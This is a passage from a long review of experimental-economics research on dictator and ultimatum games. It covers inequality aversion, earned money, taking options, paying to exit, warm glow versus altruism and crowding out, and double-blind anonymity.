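- Education mattered less. University graduates had a lower α than people who had only finished compulsory school, but their dislike of being ahead wasn't clearly different.
- Income made no clear difference, so it is unlikely that students keep more simply because they are poor.

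Students also minded inequality less than other people aged 18 to 25 did. Those who go to university may have cared less about equality to begin with, so this difference doesn't prove that studying makes people selfish. A single survey also can't separate the effect of growing older from differences between generations.

Students also give less than the general population in simpler games. Fehr and Charness report that a representative sample of Americans gave away 39% of their money in dictator games, while Caltech undergraduates gave 14%. In Norway, men and women in the general population both gave about 41%, compared with 23% for male students and 32% for female students.

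Charness and Rabin's doubts about inequality aversion may stem partly from their sample of students in Barcelona and Berkeley, since inequality aversion is rarest among students.

### What if somebody earned the money?

In all these experiments, the experimenter supplies the money and neither person has done anything to deserve it, so an equal split is an obvious standard of fairness. It is much less obvious if one of them has worked for the money.

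In a 2002 experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, dictators earned the money before dividing it. When the game was also double-blind, over 90% gave nothing, compared with 36% in Engel's collection of dictator games. Judged by this decision alone, nearly everyone would look selfish, including many people who would probably have shared money they had simply been handed. The double-blind procedure may explain part of the difference, but Fehr and Charness conclude from other experiments that it usually has only minor effects.

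Dictators also consider what the recipient has earned. In Konow's experiment (2000), the two players first produced letters, and the number each completed determined how much money there was to divide. Dictators moved the split closer to what each player had contributed. Ruffle (1998) likewise found that dictators respected what recipients had earned, even though recipients could not enforce their claim.

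People sometimes reward contribution only partly. Mikula (1973) studied pairs of Austrian army recruits in which one had apparently done 62.5% of the work and the other 37.5%. The better performers took 54.5% of the money on average when they divided it, and the worse performers took 42.7% when they did. Both averages lie between an equal split and a split in proportion to the work. But experiments of this period often deceived participants about their partners or their performance, so Konow's and Ruffle's results are more convincing.

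None of this fits a utility function that contains only the two final payoffs, which are the same whoever earned the money.

### Three ideas of a fair share

Cappelen and colleagues (2007) proposed that people compare the division with what they think each person should get, and that they disagree about what each person should get. As Fehr and Charness describe the experiment, everyone began with the same amount of money and chose how much to invest. The experimenters multiplied each investment by either four or two, chosen at random. They then paired each participant with two others in turn, and each time the participant proposed how to divide what the pair had produced.

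Suppose the dictator invests $20 and has it multiplied by four, while the other player invests $10 and has it multiplied by two. They have produced $80 and $20, so there is $100 to divide. Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals:

- A strict egalitarian thinks that each should get half, or $50.
- A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for what they invested but not for their luck. The dictator invested two thirds of the money, so her fair share is $66.67.
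- A libertarian thinks that people are entitled to whatever they produced, including the part that was due to luck. The dictator's fair share is $80.

Inequality aversion implies another division, because it applies to everything the players end up with, including the money they didn't invest. The dictator would take $55 and leave $45 to make up for the extra $10 she invested.

Holding an ideal doesn't mean following it completely. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that a dictator weighs her own money against her distance from the fair division:

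U = x − γ·(x − F)²/(2T)

Here x is what she takes, F is what she thinks is fair for her and T is the total. γ (gamma) measures how much fairness matters to her. Her best choice is to take F + T/γ, or everything if that comes to more than the total. With a γ of 5 and $100 to divide, she takes $20 more than she thinks is fair:

| Ideal | Fair amount for the dictator | Amount she takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
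| Strict egalitarian | $50 | $70 |
| Liberal egalitarian | $66.67 | $86.67 |
| Libertarian | $80 | $100 |

All three dictators care equally about fairness, yet the libertarian keeps everything. An experimenter who saw only her decision would call her selfish.

Because investments and luck varied between pairs, Cappelen and colleagues could estimate the share of people holding each ideal, which was 43.5% for strict egalitarian, 38.1% for liberal egalitarian and 18.4% for libertarian. In a 2013 study of Norwegian and German students, Cappelen and colleagues estimated 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%, in the same order. The shares evidently depend on the sample or the task. They also depend on the assumption that everyone holds one of exactly three ideals, which Fehr and Charness consider a strong assumption.

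Ideals differ even more between countries. Almås and colleagues had about 65,800 people in 60 countries decide, as spectators, whether to redistribute money between two workers, one with $6 and the other with nothing. Either a lottery or the workers' performance had determined who got the money. Fehr and Charness report that almost 75% of people in India and China held the libertarian ideal, compared with 10% to 15% in countries such as Canada and Norway, where close to half rewarded performance but not luck. Strict egalitarians made up roughly 20% to 30% of people in most countries.

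Jakiela (2015) compared American students with villagers in Kenya when dictators' own money was at stake. The students left recipients a larger share of money the recipients had earned than of money they had won by rolling a die. The villagers left a slightly smaller share when the recipients had earned the money.

A spectator can follow her ideal for free, so these surveys include people who would ignore it if it cost them money. Fehr and Charness describe evidence that such people exist. Participants who acted selfishly when nobody had earned the money also acted very selfishly when somebody had. By contrast, 70% of altruists and 60% of inequality-averse people took merit into account, for example by giving more to a better performer. Someone who keeps a windfall in the plain dictator game is more likely to be just selfish than someone who keeps money she has earned, who may well care about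 fairness.

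## Do people still give when they can take money or leave the game?

If a dictator gives because she likes the resulting split, her preference between two splits shouldn't depend on what other options she has. Suppose she has $10 and the recipient has $5, and she can give away up to $5. She gives $1, so they end up with $9 and $6. She could have given nothing, so she must prefer $9 and $6 to $10 and $5. The experimenter then adds an option to take $1 from the recipient, which would leave them with $11 and $4. She may like that even better and take the dollar. But she shouldn't switch to giving nothing, because she can still have $9 and $6, which she prefers.

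Economists use the term "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for the rule that adding an option should not change a person's choice between the existing ones. A diner who chooses soup over salad breaks this rule if she switches to salad when fish is also offered. Anyone whose utility depends only on the two players' payoffs follows the rule, however generous or spiteful they are, so a violation would count against all purely distributional preferences.

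The standard formulas make a stricter prediction. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018) point out in *Welfare-Based Altruism* that a dictator with convex preferences who gives a positive amount shouldn't react to a taking option at all. Convex means roughly that she likes a mixture of two outcomes at least as much as the worse of the two. If giving $1 is best for her, each step away from it is worse, so she likes taking $1 even less than giving nothing. Only people who gave nothing before the taking option was added should start taking.

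### What happened when dictators could take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Everyone received $5 and the dictators received another $5. Each dictator played only one of four versions, and a negative transfer means that she took money:

| Version | Dictators | Possible transfers | Gave money | Average transfer |
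| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 24 | $0 to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Take $1 | 46 | −$1, or $0 to $5 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Take $5 | 50 | −$5 to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Take $5, earned money | 47 | −$5 to $5 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If preferences were convex and depended only on payoffs, about 71% should have given in each of the first three versions. Instead, the share who gave fell to 35% and then 10%, a drop much too large to be chance. So the standard formulas can't explain most of the giving in the baseline.

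The looser rule is harder to test. Givers break it if they switch to giving exactly nothing, but not if they become takers. Nobody played two versions, so the experiment can't show whether any individual broke the rule. But if people follow it, the share giving exactly nothing shouldn't rise when taking becomes possible. That share was 29% in the baseline. List's averages imply that when dictators could take $1, about 10 of the 46 took it and about 20, or 43%, neither gave nor took. Such a rise would be expected if some people broke the rule, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

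Bardsley had run a similar experiment before List, though it wasn't published in a journal until 2008. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Breitmoser and Vorjohann report that in both studies, when people could take money, fewer gave and many chose the most selfish option, though the drop in giving wasn't always statistically significant. Bardsley suspected that the giving might be an artefact of the experiment.

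### The discomfort of choosing the meanest option

List suggests that people feel it is wrong to choose selfishly, and that how wrong it feels depends on the situation. In the baseline game, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do, and the experimenter who has just handed her the money seems to be asking her to share it. When she could have taken $5 from the other player, giving nothing looks quite restrained.

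Suppose a dictator would pay up to $2 to avoid choosing the most selfish option and otherwise wants as much money as possible. In the baseline she gives 50 cents, the smallest possible gift. When she can take $1, she gives nothing. When she can take up to $5, she takes $4.50. An experimenter who saw only the baseline would think she cared about the recipient.

The median dictator in the third version did take exactly $4.50. But those who gave in the baseline gave $1.88 on average, far more than they needed to avoid the meanest option, so most of them must have had some further reason. (Krupka and Weber explain the same results by social norms.)

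In the version with earned money, everyone sorted mail for a charity for 30 minutes. The dictators earned $10 for this work and the recipients $5. Two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything. People seem to find it worse to take a stranger's wages than money the experimenter handed out. As in the earlier experiments with earned money, final payoffs alone can't explain this.

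### Does a taking option change who seems to own the money?

A defender of distributional preferences could reply that dictators don't know whose money it is. If the rules allow a dictator to take the recipient's $5, she may conclude that the whole $15 is rightfully hers. Her idea of a fair split would then have changed, but she might care about fairness as much as before.

Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested this online with 881 Danish adults. Dictators started with 200 kroner and recipients with 100, about $50 in total. Some dictators could give up to 100 kroner but not take any, and others could also take up to 100. In two further versions, each player first earned 150 kroner by counting coloured cells in a grid. Because both had done the same work for the same pay, their claims to the money were fairly clearly equal.

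| Source of the money | Gave when they could only give | Gave when they could also take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenter | 73.9% | 33.9% |
| Equal work for equal pay | 70.8% | 35.6% |

The drop was about as large when both players had earned the money, so uncertainty about ownership doesn't explain it. It was also similar for men and women, for younger and older people, and for those with more and less education. List's result is therefore not limited to American students.

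### Most people still don't take everything

Most dictators passed up money in every version of these experiments, although the experiments are sometimes cited as proof that dictators are selfish. In List's experiment, no more than half took the full $5. The Danish experiment casts doubt on List's suspicion that nearly everyone would take it under full anonymity and with suitable wording. It was double-blind, because only the national statistics office could link participants' codes to their names. The dictators could take 100 kroner but on average took only 21, and a third still gave.

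Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, give a clearer picture of the selfish minority. In their Czech experiment, dictators received €15 and recipients €5. The share of dictators who gave was 64% when they could only give and 42% when they could also take up to €3. The share who chose the most selfish option hardly changed, at 36% and 32%. The rest were less selfish in both versions, but how much less depended on the options they had. With only 71 dictators across the two versions, the fall in giving was borderline statistically significant.

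Abraham and Krčál also wondered whether the game is too strange to reveal what people want. In two other versions, recipients chose whether to enter, much as someone in need chooses whether to ask for help. Giving then fell only from 50% to 43% when taking became possible. If this smaller drop is real, it would mean that distributional preferences predict behaviour better in more natural settings. However, the difference between this drop and the larger one was not significant in a direct test, so it may be due to chance in small samples.

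### What the pooled studies add

Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games found that giving dictators the option to take money had no statistically significant effect on giving. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2013) traced this result to how Engel had coded the option and found that it reduced giving substantially. Grech and colleagues corrected further errors in the data and estimated a reduction of 6.5 percentage points, but couldn't rule out zero. These meta-analyses compare experiments that also differ in many other ways. Experiments that randomly assigned people to versions of the game are better evidence, and they all point to less giving when taking is possible.

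In a related group of experiments, the only change is that the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible splits are the same as in the ordinary game, so dictators who cared only about the final split would choose the same one in both, whether or not their preferences were convex. Across 39 experiments, *Taking games* found that dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when taking it and 27.5% when giving it. Many individual studies found no difference and a few found the reverse, so the effect is probably modest.

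People also seem to dislike taking as such. *Taking games* describes an experiment by Korenok and colleagues (2018) in which dictators could choose between a giving game and a taking game with the same possible payoffs. A large majority chose the giving game, and dictators would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. Both this result and the lower giving in List's experiment make sense if people regard taking as worse than failing to give. They could then feel decent about giving nothing when they had the option to take, and they would take less when taking was the only way to get any money.

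### Paying to leave

People may also give because they are in a situation where somebody expects it. If so, some of them should be willing to pay to get out. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested this with 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University:

1. Each dictator decided how to divide $10 with a stranger in the same room, who didn't yet know that there was a game.
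2. The experimenters then made a surprise offer. She could take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game.
3. If she refused, the experimenters carried out her original division and gave the stranger the instructions, so that the stranger knew what she had been able to do.

Eleven of the 40 left. They included nine of the 27 who had decided to give something.

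Nobody who cares only about payoffs should leave with $9 when the stranger then gets nothing. A selfish person would rather stay and keep $10. Someone who wants the stranger to have money would rather stay, keep $9 and give $1. An inequality-averse person would also prefer $9 and $1 to $9 and nothing, since the gap is smaller. Unlike the drop in giving in List's experiment, this result doesn't depend on convexity, and it shows up in individual choices.

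The dictators might also have left to escape responsibility, to avoid having to choose, or because they assumed that the experimenters wanted them to accept the offer. Dana and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a private version of the game, in which the strangers never learned that anyone had divided money. Any gift came with a note that thanked them for their time and described the money as an additional payment. All three reasons for leaving still applied, but only one of 24 dictators left, compared with nine of 21 in a repeat of the original version.

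So most of those who left apparently cared what the stranger would know. Dana and colleagues suggest a formula in which a dictator dislikes departing from what she thinks the recipient expects:

U = X − m − a·|e − m|

Here X is the money she has to divide, m is her gift, e is the gift she thinks the recipient expects, and a measures how much she minds departing from it. If she leaves, the recipient expects nothing, so her utility is simply $9. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the recipient expects $5:

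| a | Stay and give nothing | Stay and give $5 | Leave with $9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |

The first dictator stays and keeps everything. The other two leave. Without the offer, one of them would have kept everything and the other would have given half. This fits the data in that both givers and non-givers left.

The formula is a version of guilt aversion, so the result refutes only the narrow kind of social preferences. The formula also can't explain all the results, because it implies that a giver should always leave unless she thinks the recipient expects no more than $1. Across the two studies, 17 of the 43 people who had decided to give in the original game left, but the other 26 stayed and gave. In the private version, where the recipient expected nothing, 13 of the 24 dictators still gave, and the average gift across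 all 24 was $1.79. That was less than the $2.67 in the original version, but the difference could be chance. Dana and colleagues accept that some people genuinely care about others' welfare.

### Who avoids the game?

Some people who share seem to like sharing, while others share reluctantly and would rather not have had the opportunity. *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006) found that 74% of people shared when they had to play a dictator game, and fewer did when they could avoid it for free. Breitmoser and Vorjohann put the proportion of reluctant sharers at 20% to 60% in this experiment and two similar ones, including one by Dana and colleagues.

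Another version of the same study, *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, reports what happened when the experimenters changed the price of playing:

- When they paid people extra to enter the game, more entered, but mainly those who shared least.
- When entering cost money, fewer entered, but those who did shared generously.

Suppose two people both dislike being in a position where they feel they ought to share. If they entered the game, one would give $1 and the other $5. A $2 bonus for entering is enough to bring in the first, but the second would still lose $3. So the bonus attracts the person who gives less. By contrast, somebody who pays to enter and then shares must want to share.

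This is a serious problem for using the plain dictator game to predict generosity elsewhere, because the game makes everyone decide whether to give. In daily life, people can cross the street to avoid a beggar, and some of the most generous dictators may be the most eager to cross. Distributional preferences alone can explain why people who pay to enter the game share, but not why others share only when they can't avoid it.

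### Avoiding a fundraiser at the door

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, looked for reluctant givers outside the laboratory. They sent fundraisers door to door in the United States and left flyers on some households' doorknobs beforehand saying when the fundraiser would come. People who enjoy giving or want to help the charity should then try to be home, while people who give only because they dislike saying no should try to be out, or at least not answer the door.

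*The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, lists 3,166 households that got no flyer, 3,432 that got a flyer, and 1,070 that got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want a visit. The study's working paper reports that the flyers reduced the share of households opening the door by 10% to 25%, and that the box also reduced giving by 30%, mostly by eliminating donations under $10.

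Wanting the charity to have money and enjoying the act of giving are both reasons to open the door, so neither can explain those lost donations. Larger donations fell less, so the people who gave them probably wanted to give. In the published article, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that saying no to a fundraiser felt about as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was from the same state and $1.40 if it wasn't. They conclude that the average household would have been better off without the visit. In their own summary of the study, they propose letting people opt out.

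Some people who avoided the fundraiser may have given to charity in another way, in which case they cared about helping but disliked being asked in person. Others may not have wanted to be disturbed by any visitor. A doorstep conversation also puts much more pressure on people than an anonymous game does. DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar results for telephone appeals and charity auctions, but less so for requests by mail. The study is therefore good evidence that people sometimes give unwillingly, but weak evidence about how often dictators do.

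### The same offer can be kind or unkind

The experiments so far changed the options of the person who gave or took. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) instead changed what somebody else could have done. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chose between two offers. One was always $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder (in round numbers). The other was an equal split in one version, and $10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder in another.

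Responders rejected the $2 offer more often when the proposer could have offered half than when the only alternative was to offer nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies no difference, because a responder who faces the $2 offer has the same choice in both versions.

This clearly refutes the idea that responders care only about payoffs. Reciprocity predicts the result, since it is mean to pass up an equal split and rather kind to pass up the chance to keep everything. Inequality aversion may still be one motive among several, since some responders may reject $2 because they can't stand getting less than the proposer. Reciprocity also doesn't explain why dictators give, because they have no kindness to repay.

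### Can social preferences include a reference point?

Breitmoser and Vorjohann think that people do care about others, but that what they care about is how well others do relative to a reference point, such as what they had before or expected to get. With two players, the formula is:

U = v(x − r) + a·v(y − s)

Here r is the dictator's reference point, s is the recipient's, and a is the weight the dictator puts on the recipient. The function v comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices. It is S-shaped, so a dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. Losses also usually count for more than equal gains.

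This can explain why people pay to leave. If the recipient knows about the game, she may expect $4, and a gift of $2 then feels like a loss. If she never hears about the game, she expects nothing and feels no loss. A dictator who cares about her may therefore prefer to pay $1 to keep her from finding out.

The formula can also explain why some givers become takers. Once the recipient has fallen below her reference point, each further dollar she loses matters less than the one before. A dictator might therefore prefer giving $1 to giving nothing or taking $1, but prefer taking $5 to all three. These preferences aren't convex, but they obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A dictator who switches from giving $1 to giving nothing when taking becomes possible violates that rule, and the formula can explain the switch only if the reference points also move.

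A theory with movable reference points could fit almost anything, so it needs to be tested on data it wasn't fitted to. Breitmoser and Vorjohann did this with about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in nine earlier experiments, fitting the formula to some kinds of dictator game and using it to predict behaviour in others. It predicted substantially better than Andreoni and Miller's constant-elasticity formula, which has no reference points. Adding the pleasure of giving, or envy and guilt, to Andreoni and Miller's formula did not reliably improve it. Breitmoser and Vorjohann also found three groups of people, whom they describe as non-givers, altruistic givers and givers who respond to social pressure.

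This is still a theory of social preferences in Fehr and Charness's broad sense, but it no longer includes the narrow claim that a given pair of payoffs always has the same value to a dictator.

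## Do givers care about the recipient's money or about their own act of giving?

A dictator who sends $3 may want the stranger to have the money, or she may want the satisfaction of giving it (warm glow). The plain dictator game can't separate these motives, because the recipient starts with nothing and ends up with exactly what the dictator gives. Experimenters can separate them by providing some of the recipient's money themselves. A dictator who wants the stranger to have $3 should be just as happy for the experimenter to provide it, but one who wants the satisfaction of giving won't be.

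Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, covered both motives with one utility function:

U = u(x, G, g)

Here x is the money she keeps, g is her own gift, and G is everything the recipient ends up with, including g and whatever others provide. People can differ in which of these they care about:

- A pure altruist cares only about x and G, so she doesn't mind who provides the money.
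- A pure warm-glow giver cares only about x and g. What the recipient ends up with doesn't matter to her.
- A mixed giver, or "impure altruist", cares about all three.

"Pure altruist" is a slightly misleading name because it covers anyone who cares only about how much each player ends up with, including an inequality-averse dictator.

### Moving $3 before the game starts

Suppose the dictator has $18 and the recipient has $2. She gives $6, so they end up with $12 and $8. In another version, the experimenter moves $3 beforehand, so they start with $15 and $5. A pure altruist can still reach $12 and $8 by giving $3. She preferred that split before, so she should choose it again, and her gift falls by exactly $3. (If she had given less than $3 in the first version, she would now give nothing.)

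A pure warm-glow giver ignores the recipient's extra $3 and gives less only because she has less herself. If she always gives a third of her money, her gift falls from $6 to $5.

A mixed giver falls somewhere in between. To work out where, we need a specific formula, such as the one that Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use:

U = (1 − a − b)·ln x + a·ln G + b·ln g

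The weight a measures altruism and b measures warm glow. The logarithms (ln) mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. All three of these people give $6 in the first version:

| Giver | a | b | Gift out of $18 | Gift out of $15 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure altruist | 0.40 | 0 | $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Mixed | 0.16 | 0.20 | $6.00 | $4.52 | $1.48 |
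| Pure warm glow | 0 | 1/3 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |

Economists call this reduction crowding out, because they first wanted to know whether government grants displace private donations. Crowding out is 100% for the pure altruist, 49% for the mixed giver and 33% for the warm-glow giver.

### What dictators did

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, ran this experiment with students at Penn State University. The average gift fell by only 86 cents, from $3.48 when dictators had $18 to $2.62 when they had $15, according to Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators’ Giving*. But many dictators with $18 gave nothing, and such people couldn't give any less with $15. Allowing for this, Bolton and Katok estimate crowding out at 74%. That estimate was only just significantly below 100%, even after they pooled two versions of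 the $15 game.

The people who split the money equally gave $8 out of $18 and $5 out of $15, so both players ended up with $10 each time. This is how pure altruists would behave, but people who split equally on principle would do the same.

Korenok and colleagues tested the mixed model on individuals. They gave 119 dictators a consistency test like Andreoni and Miller's, with 18 decisions each, but also varied how much each player started with. Caring only about the two payoffs could consistently explain the choices of 40% of the dictators. That share rose to 66% when the dictators were allowed to care about the size of their gift as well.

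About 90% of Andreoni and Miller's participants had passed the payoffs-only test. Korenok and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Andreoni and Miller gave recipients no money to start with, so crowding out couldn't arise.

The mixed model had to do at least as well, because it includes pure altruism as a special case. Still, about 95% of simulated people who chose at random failed its test. The 30 of 119 dictators who never gave anything passed both tests, because completely selfish choices fit both models. Of the 89 who gave at least once, only 18 (20%) fit the payoffs-only model and 48 (54%) fit the mixed one. Nearly half of the givers fit neither perfectly, though many of their contradictions were small.

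The mixed model may also partly explain why recipients ended up with less when List let dictators take money from them. If a dictator can take the recipient's $5, she in effect starts with $15 and the recipient with nothing. Leaving the recipient $5 then counts as a gift of $5, so she can feel generous without adding anything. Korenok and colleagues predicted from their own data that this option would cut recipients' average payoff from $6.43 to $3.58. In List's experiment, it fell from $6.33 to $2.52.

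Incomplete crowding out could come from the reference points in Breitmoser and Vorjohann's theory instead of from warm glow. If the recipient's reference point is the money she started with, ending up with $5 is a gain for her when she started with $2, but not when she started with $5. A dictator who wants her to gain will therefore cut the gift by less than $3, even if giving brings no pleasure in itself. Adding warm glow didn't reliably improve Breitmoser and Vorjohann's predictions, so the success with List's data may not generalise.

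### Giving when the gift changes nothing

A more direct test makes the gift useless to the recipient. Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, had students at Saint Cloud State University choose a charity to receive $10 from the experimenter. Each student then got $10 of her own and could give any of it to the same charity. For every dollar she gave, the experimenter gave a dollar less, so the charity got $10 whatever she did. (In the last session, both amounts were $15.) The experiment was double-blind.

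A pure altruist should give nothing when the gift doesn't help the charity. Yet 57% of the students in this experiment gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of their money. In similar experiments where gifts did help the charity, people gave between 30% and 50%. The comparison suggests that warm glow could account for a large part of charitable giving in the laboratory, although it is between different groups of people.

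There are two other explanations for these gifts:

- Some students may have been confused, and the only possible mistake was to give too much. The figures above cover only the 102 students who later answered a question about the rules correctly. But when the experimenters added a short quiz just before the decision, the share who gave fell from 77% to 51%, even among students who passed the later check. The average gift hardly changed.
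- Every dollar a student gave saved the experimenter a dollar. Crumpler and Grossman accept that some students may have wanted to help the experimenter, or thought that they were supposed to give.

### When others have already given a lot

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that crowding out should depend on how much the recipient already has. Giving $10 worth of books helps a child with none more than a child with plenty, but the donor's satisfaction from giving is the same in both cases. A donor who cares about both the child and the act of giving therefore acts more like a pure altruist when others have given little and more like a warm-glow giver when others have given a lot.

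The researchers tested this with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh, pairing each with a different child whose home had burned down. The Red Cross would give the child books, paid for by a fixed donation from a foundation and whatever the student added. Nobody else was buying books for these children. Each student made six decisions, one of which counted, and gave $20.82 on average out of $40 or $46.

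When the experimenters took $6 from the student and added it to the foundation's donation, crowding out was 97% if the foundation's donation was originally $4 and 82% if it was originally $28. Only the 82% figure differs significantly from the 100% that pure altruism predicts, although the evidence that the two figures differ from each other is weaker (p = 0.07).

Incomplete crowding out alone doesn't show that someone is a mixed giver. A pure warm-glow giver who always gives away 80% of her money would cut her gift by $4.80 if she lost $6, which is also crowding out of 80%. A better test for warm glow alone is to raise the foundation's donation while leaving the student's money unchanged, because a pure warm-glow giver shouldn't react. The students evidently did care what the child received, since they cut their gifts by about 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation when it had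 given little, and by about 42 cents when it had given a lot.

Across all the students, warm glow made up only about 3% of the combined weight on altruism and warm glow. By these estimates, people in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment should have given about 5% of their money, but they gave 20%. Either warm glow was stronger in that setting, or some of the giving had another cause.

The results may also help explain why government grants seem to displace so little private giving. Bolton and Katok cite field studies with displacement estimates of 5% to 28%. Large charities already receive so much that one person's donation hardly changes the total, so people who still donate to them may do so mostly for the warm glow.

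### Sorting people into four types

Gangadharan and co-authors (2018) devised a quick way to classify donors. Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring strength of altruistic motives*, used it online with 357 people, who each had 100 points worth £1 in total:

1. Each person chose how much to give to a charity, knowing that the experimenters would top up her gift to 100 points. As in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, her gift made no difference to the charity.
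2. She then got an unexpected chance to give more, with no top-up, so that every point she gave was an extra point for the charity.

Someone who gives only in the first step counts as a warm-glow giver, and someone who gives only in the second as a pure altruist. Those who give in both are mixed, and those who give in neither are non-donors. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues had also classified their participants, by estimating a and b for each student, but the results look very different:

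| Type | Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure altruist | 43.5% | 9% |
| Mixed | 38.8% | 48% |
| Pure warm glow | 9% | 36% |
| Non-donor or unclassified | 8% | 6% |

Part of the difference probably comes from a flaw in the two-step method. Eighty-three people gave all 100 points in the first step, so they had nothing left to give in the second. They make up about two thirds of the warm-glow givers, but many might have given again if they could. The stakes were also tiny, and experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that people may treat £1 much like imaginary money.

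The method also assumes that the first gift uses up a person's warm glow, so that any second gift must come from altruism. Gangadharan and co-authors checked this by having 18 people do the first step twice. None of them gave the second time, which supports the assumption, but the sample is very small.

### How strong is each motive in one person?

Two mixed givers may have quite different motives, so Chan and colleagues used the same two decisions to measure the strength of each. Suppose someone gives 20 points in the first step and 30 in the second. In the first step, she keeps 80 points and gives 20 that don't help the charity, so her weight on warm glow must be a quarter of her weight on her own money. After the second step, she has 50 points and the charity has 130, so her weight on altruism must be 2.6 times her weight on her own money. (Both results follow from the logarithmic formula.)

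The altruism weight is one half even for someone who gives nothing in the second step, because the charity already has 100 points. Chan and colleagues therefore rescale both weights to start at zero and calculate altruism's share of their sum. That share is 73% for this person and 29% for someone who gives 40 points and then 10, although both gave 50 in total.

They could calculate this share for only 48% of their participants, mostly because many of the others had given everything. They also asked what had mattered most to people the last time they gave to charity. Those who answered "the total amount given by everyone" had higher altruism scores than the rest. But their scores weren't significantly higher than those of people who answered "the amount that you personally gave", which is the most important comparison. The measure is promising, but researchers can't yet use it to learn much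 about any one person.

### Do results from charities apply to strangers?

Most of the evidence for strong altruism or strong warm glow comes from gifts to charities, and people treat charities differently from other recipients. *Using social norms to explain giving behavior* (Eckel, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which dictators gave 45% of their money to charities but only 21% to students. In the paper's own survey, students rated an equal split as the most appropriate gift to another student, and giving everything as the most appropriate gift to a charity.

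Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) repeated the $18/$2 and $15/$5 comparison with charities as recipients. As Crumpler and Grossman describe it, there was no crowding out when the experimenters just told people the starting amounts, compared with 74% among Bolton and Katok's strangers. When the experimenters instead told people that they had started with $20 and paid a tax that went to the charity, crowding out was complete. So results from strangers don't fully apply to charities, and even with one kind of recipient, the wording can determine whether crowding out is absent or complete.

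### What is the warm glow?

Eckel, Grossman and Johnston argued that their results support warm glow, because people who know their taxes went to charity already feel they have given. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues instead assume that paying a tax doesn't produce the glow of a voluntary gift. If researchers can decide after an experiment which payments produce a glow, warm glow can explain either result.

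Saying that people give because they like giving explains little unless we know what they like about it. Andreoni himself mentioned social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives. Bolton and Katok think the satisfaction may be relief at having met an obligation. Part of their evidence is that dictators gave much more when the instructions described a "distribution task" than when they described a game.

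People who give out of pride and people who give to relieve guilt can give the same amount and show the same crowding out, but only the first should welcome the chance to give. Both kinds seem to exist, since some dictators in the earlier experiments paid to leave the game, while others paid to enter it and then shared generously.

Evren and Minardi (2011) also suggest testing whether a person values having selfish options even if she doesn't intend to use them. In their theory, someone who feels warm glow does, presumably because a gift means more when she could have kept the money. This fits pride much better than guilt, which selfish options would make worse.

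The warm glow could also come from looking generous or from following a social norm, as Drouvelis and Marx (2021) argue for charitable donations. If so, it should change with who is watching and what people think others approve of, even if the gift and the recipient stay the same.

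## Do people give to look good to others or to themselves?

In most anonymous games, the experimenter can still see what each dictator gave. A dictator may not want the experimenter to think she is greedy, or may worry that experimenters don't invite greedy people back. If she gives for either reason, she should give less when the experimenter can't find out how much she gave.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

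Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, tested this with an elaborate double-blind procedure. (The journal version appeared in 1994.)

1. Fifteen people sat in one room and fourteen recipients in another. One of the fifteen acted as a monitor and gave each of the others an unmarked envelope.
2. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The other two contained only twenty blank slips.
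3. Each person opened her envelope inside a large cardboard box. She kept ten pieces of paper, in any mix of bills and slips, and sealed the other ten in the envelope.
4. The monitor took the envelopes to the second room, where each recipient opened one and kept what was inside.

The blank slips made every returned envelope equally thick, so nobody could feel how much money it held. A recipient who found only slips couldn't be sure that someone had kept all the money, because her envelope might never have contained any.

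Across three sessions, two thirds of the 36 dictators who had money gave nothing, and 84% gave at most $1. Two gave half, and one gave $9. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because they care what others will think of them. They estimated that roughly 11% of people, the share who gave $3 or more, have a real preference for fairness.

### Was it the secrecy or the instructions?

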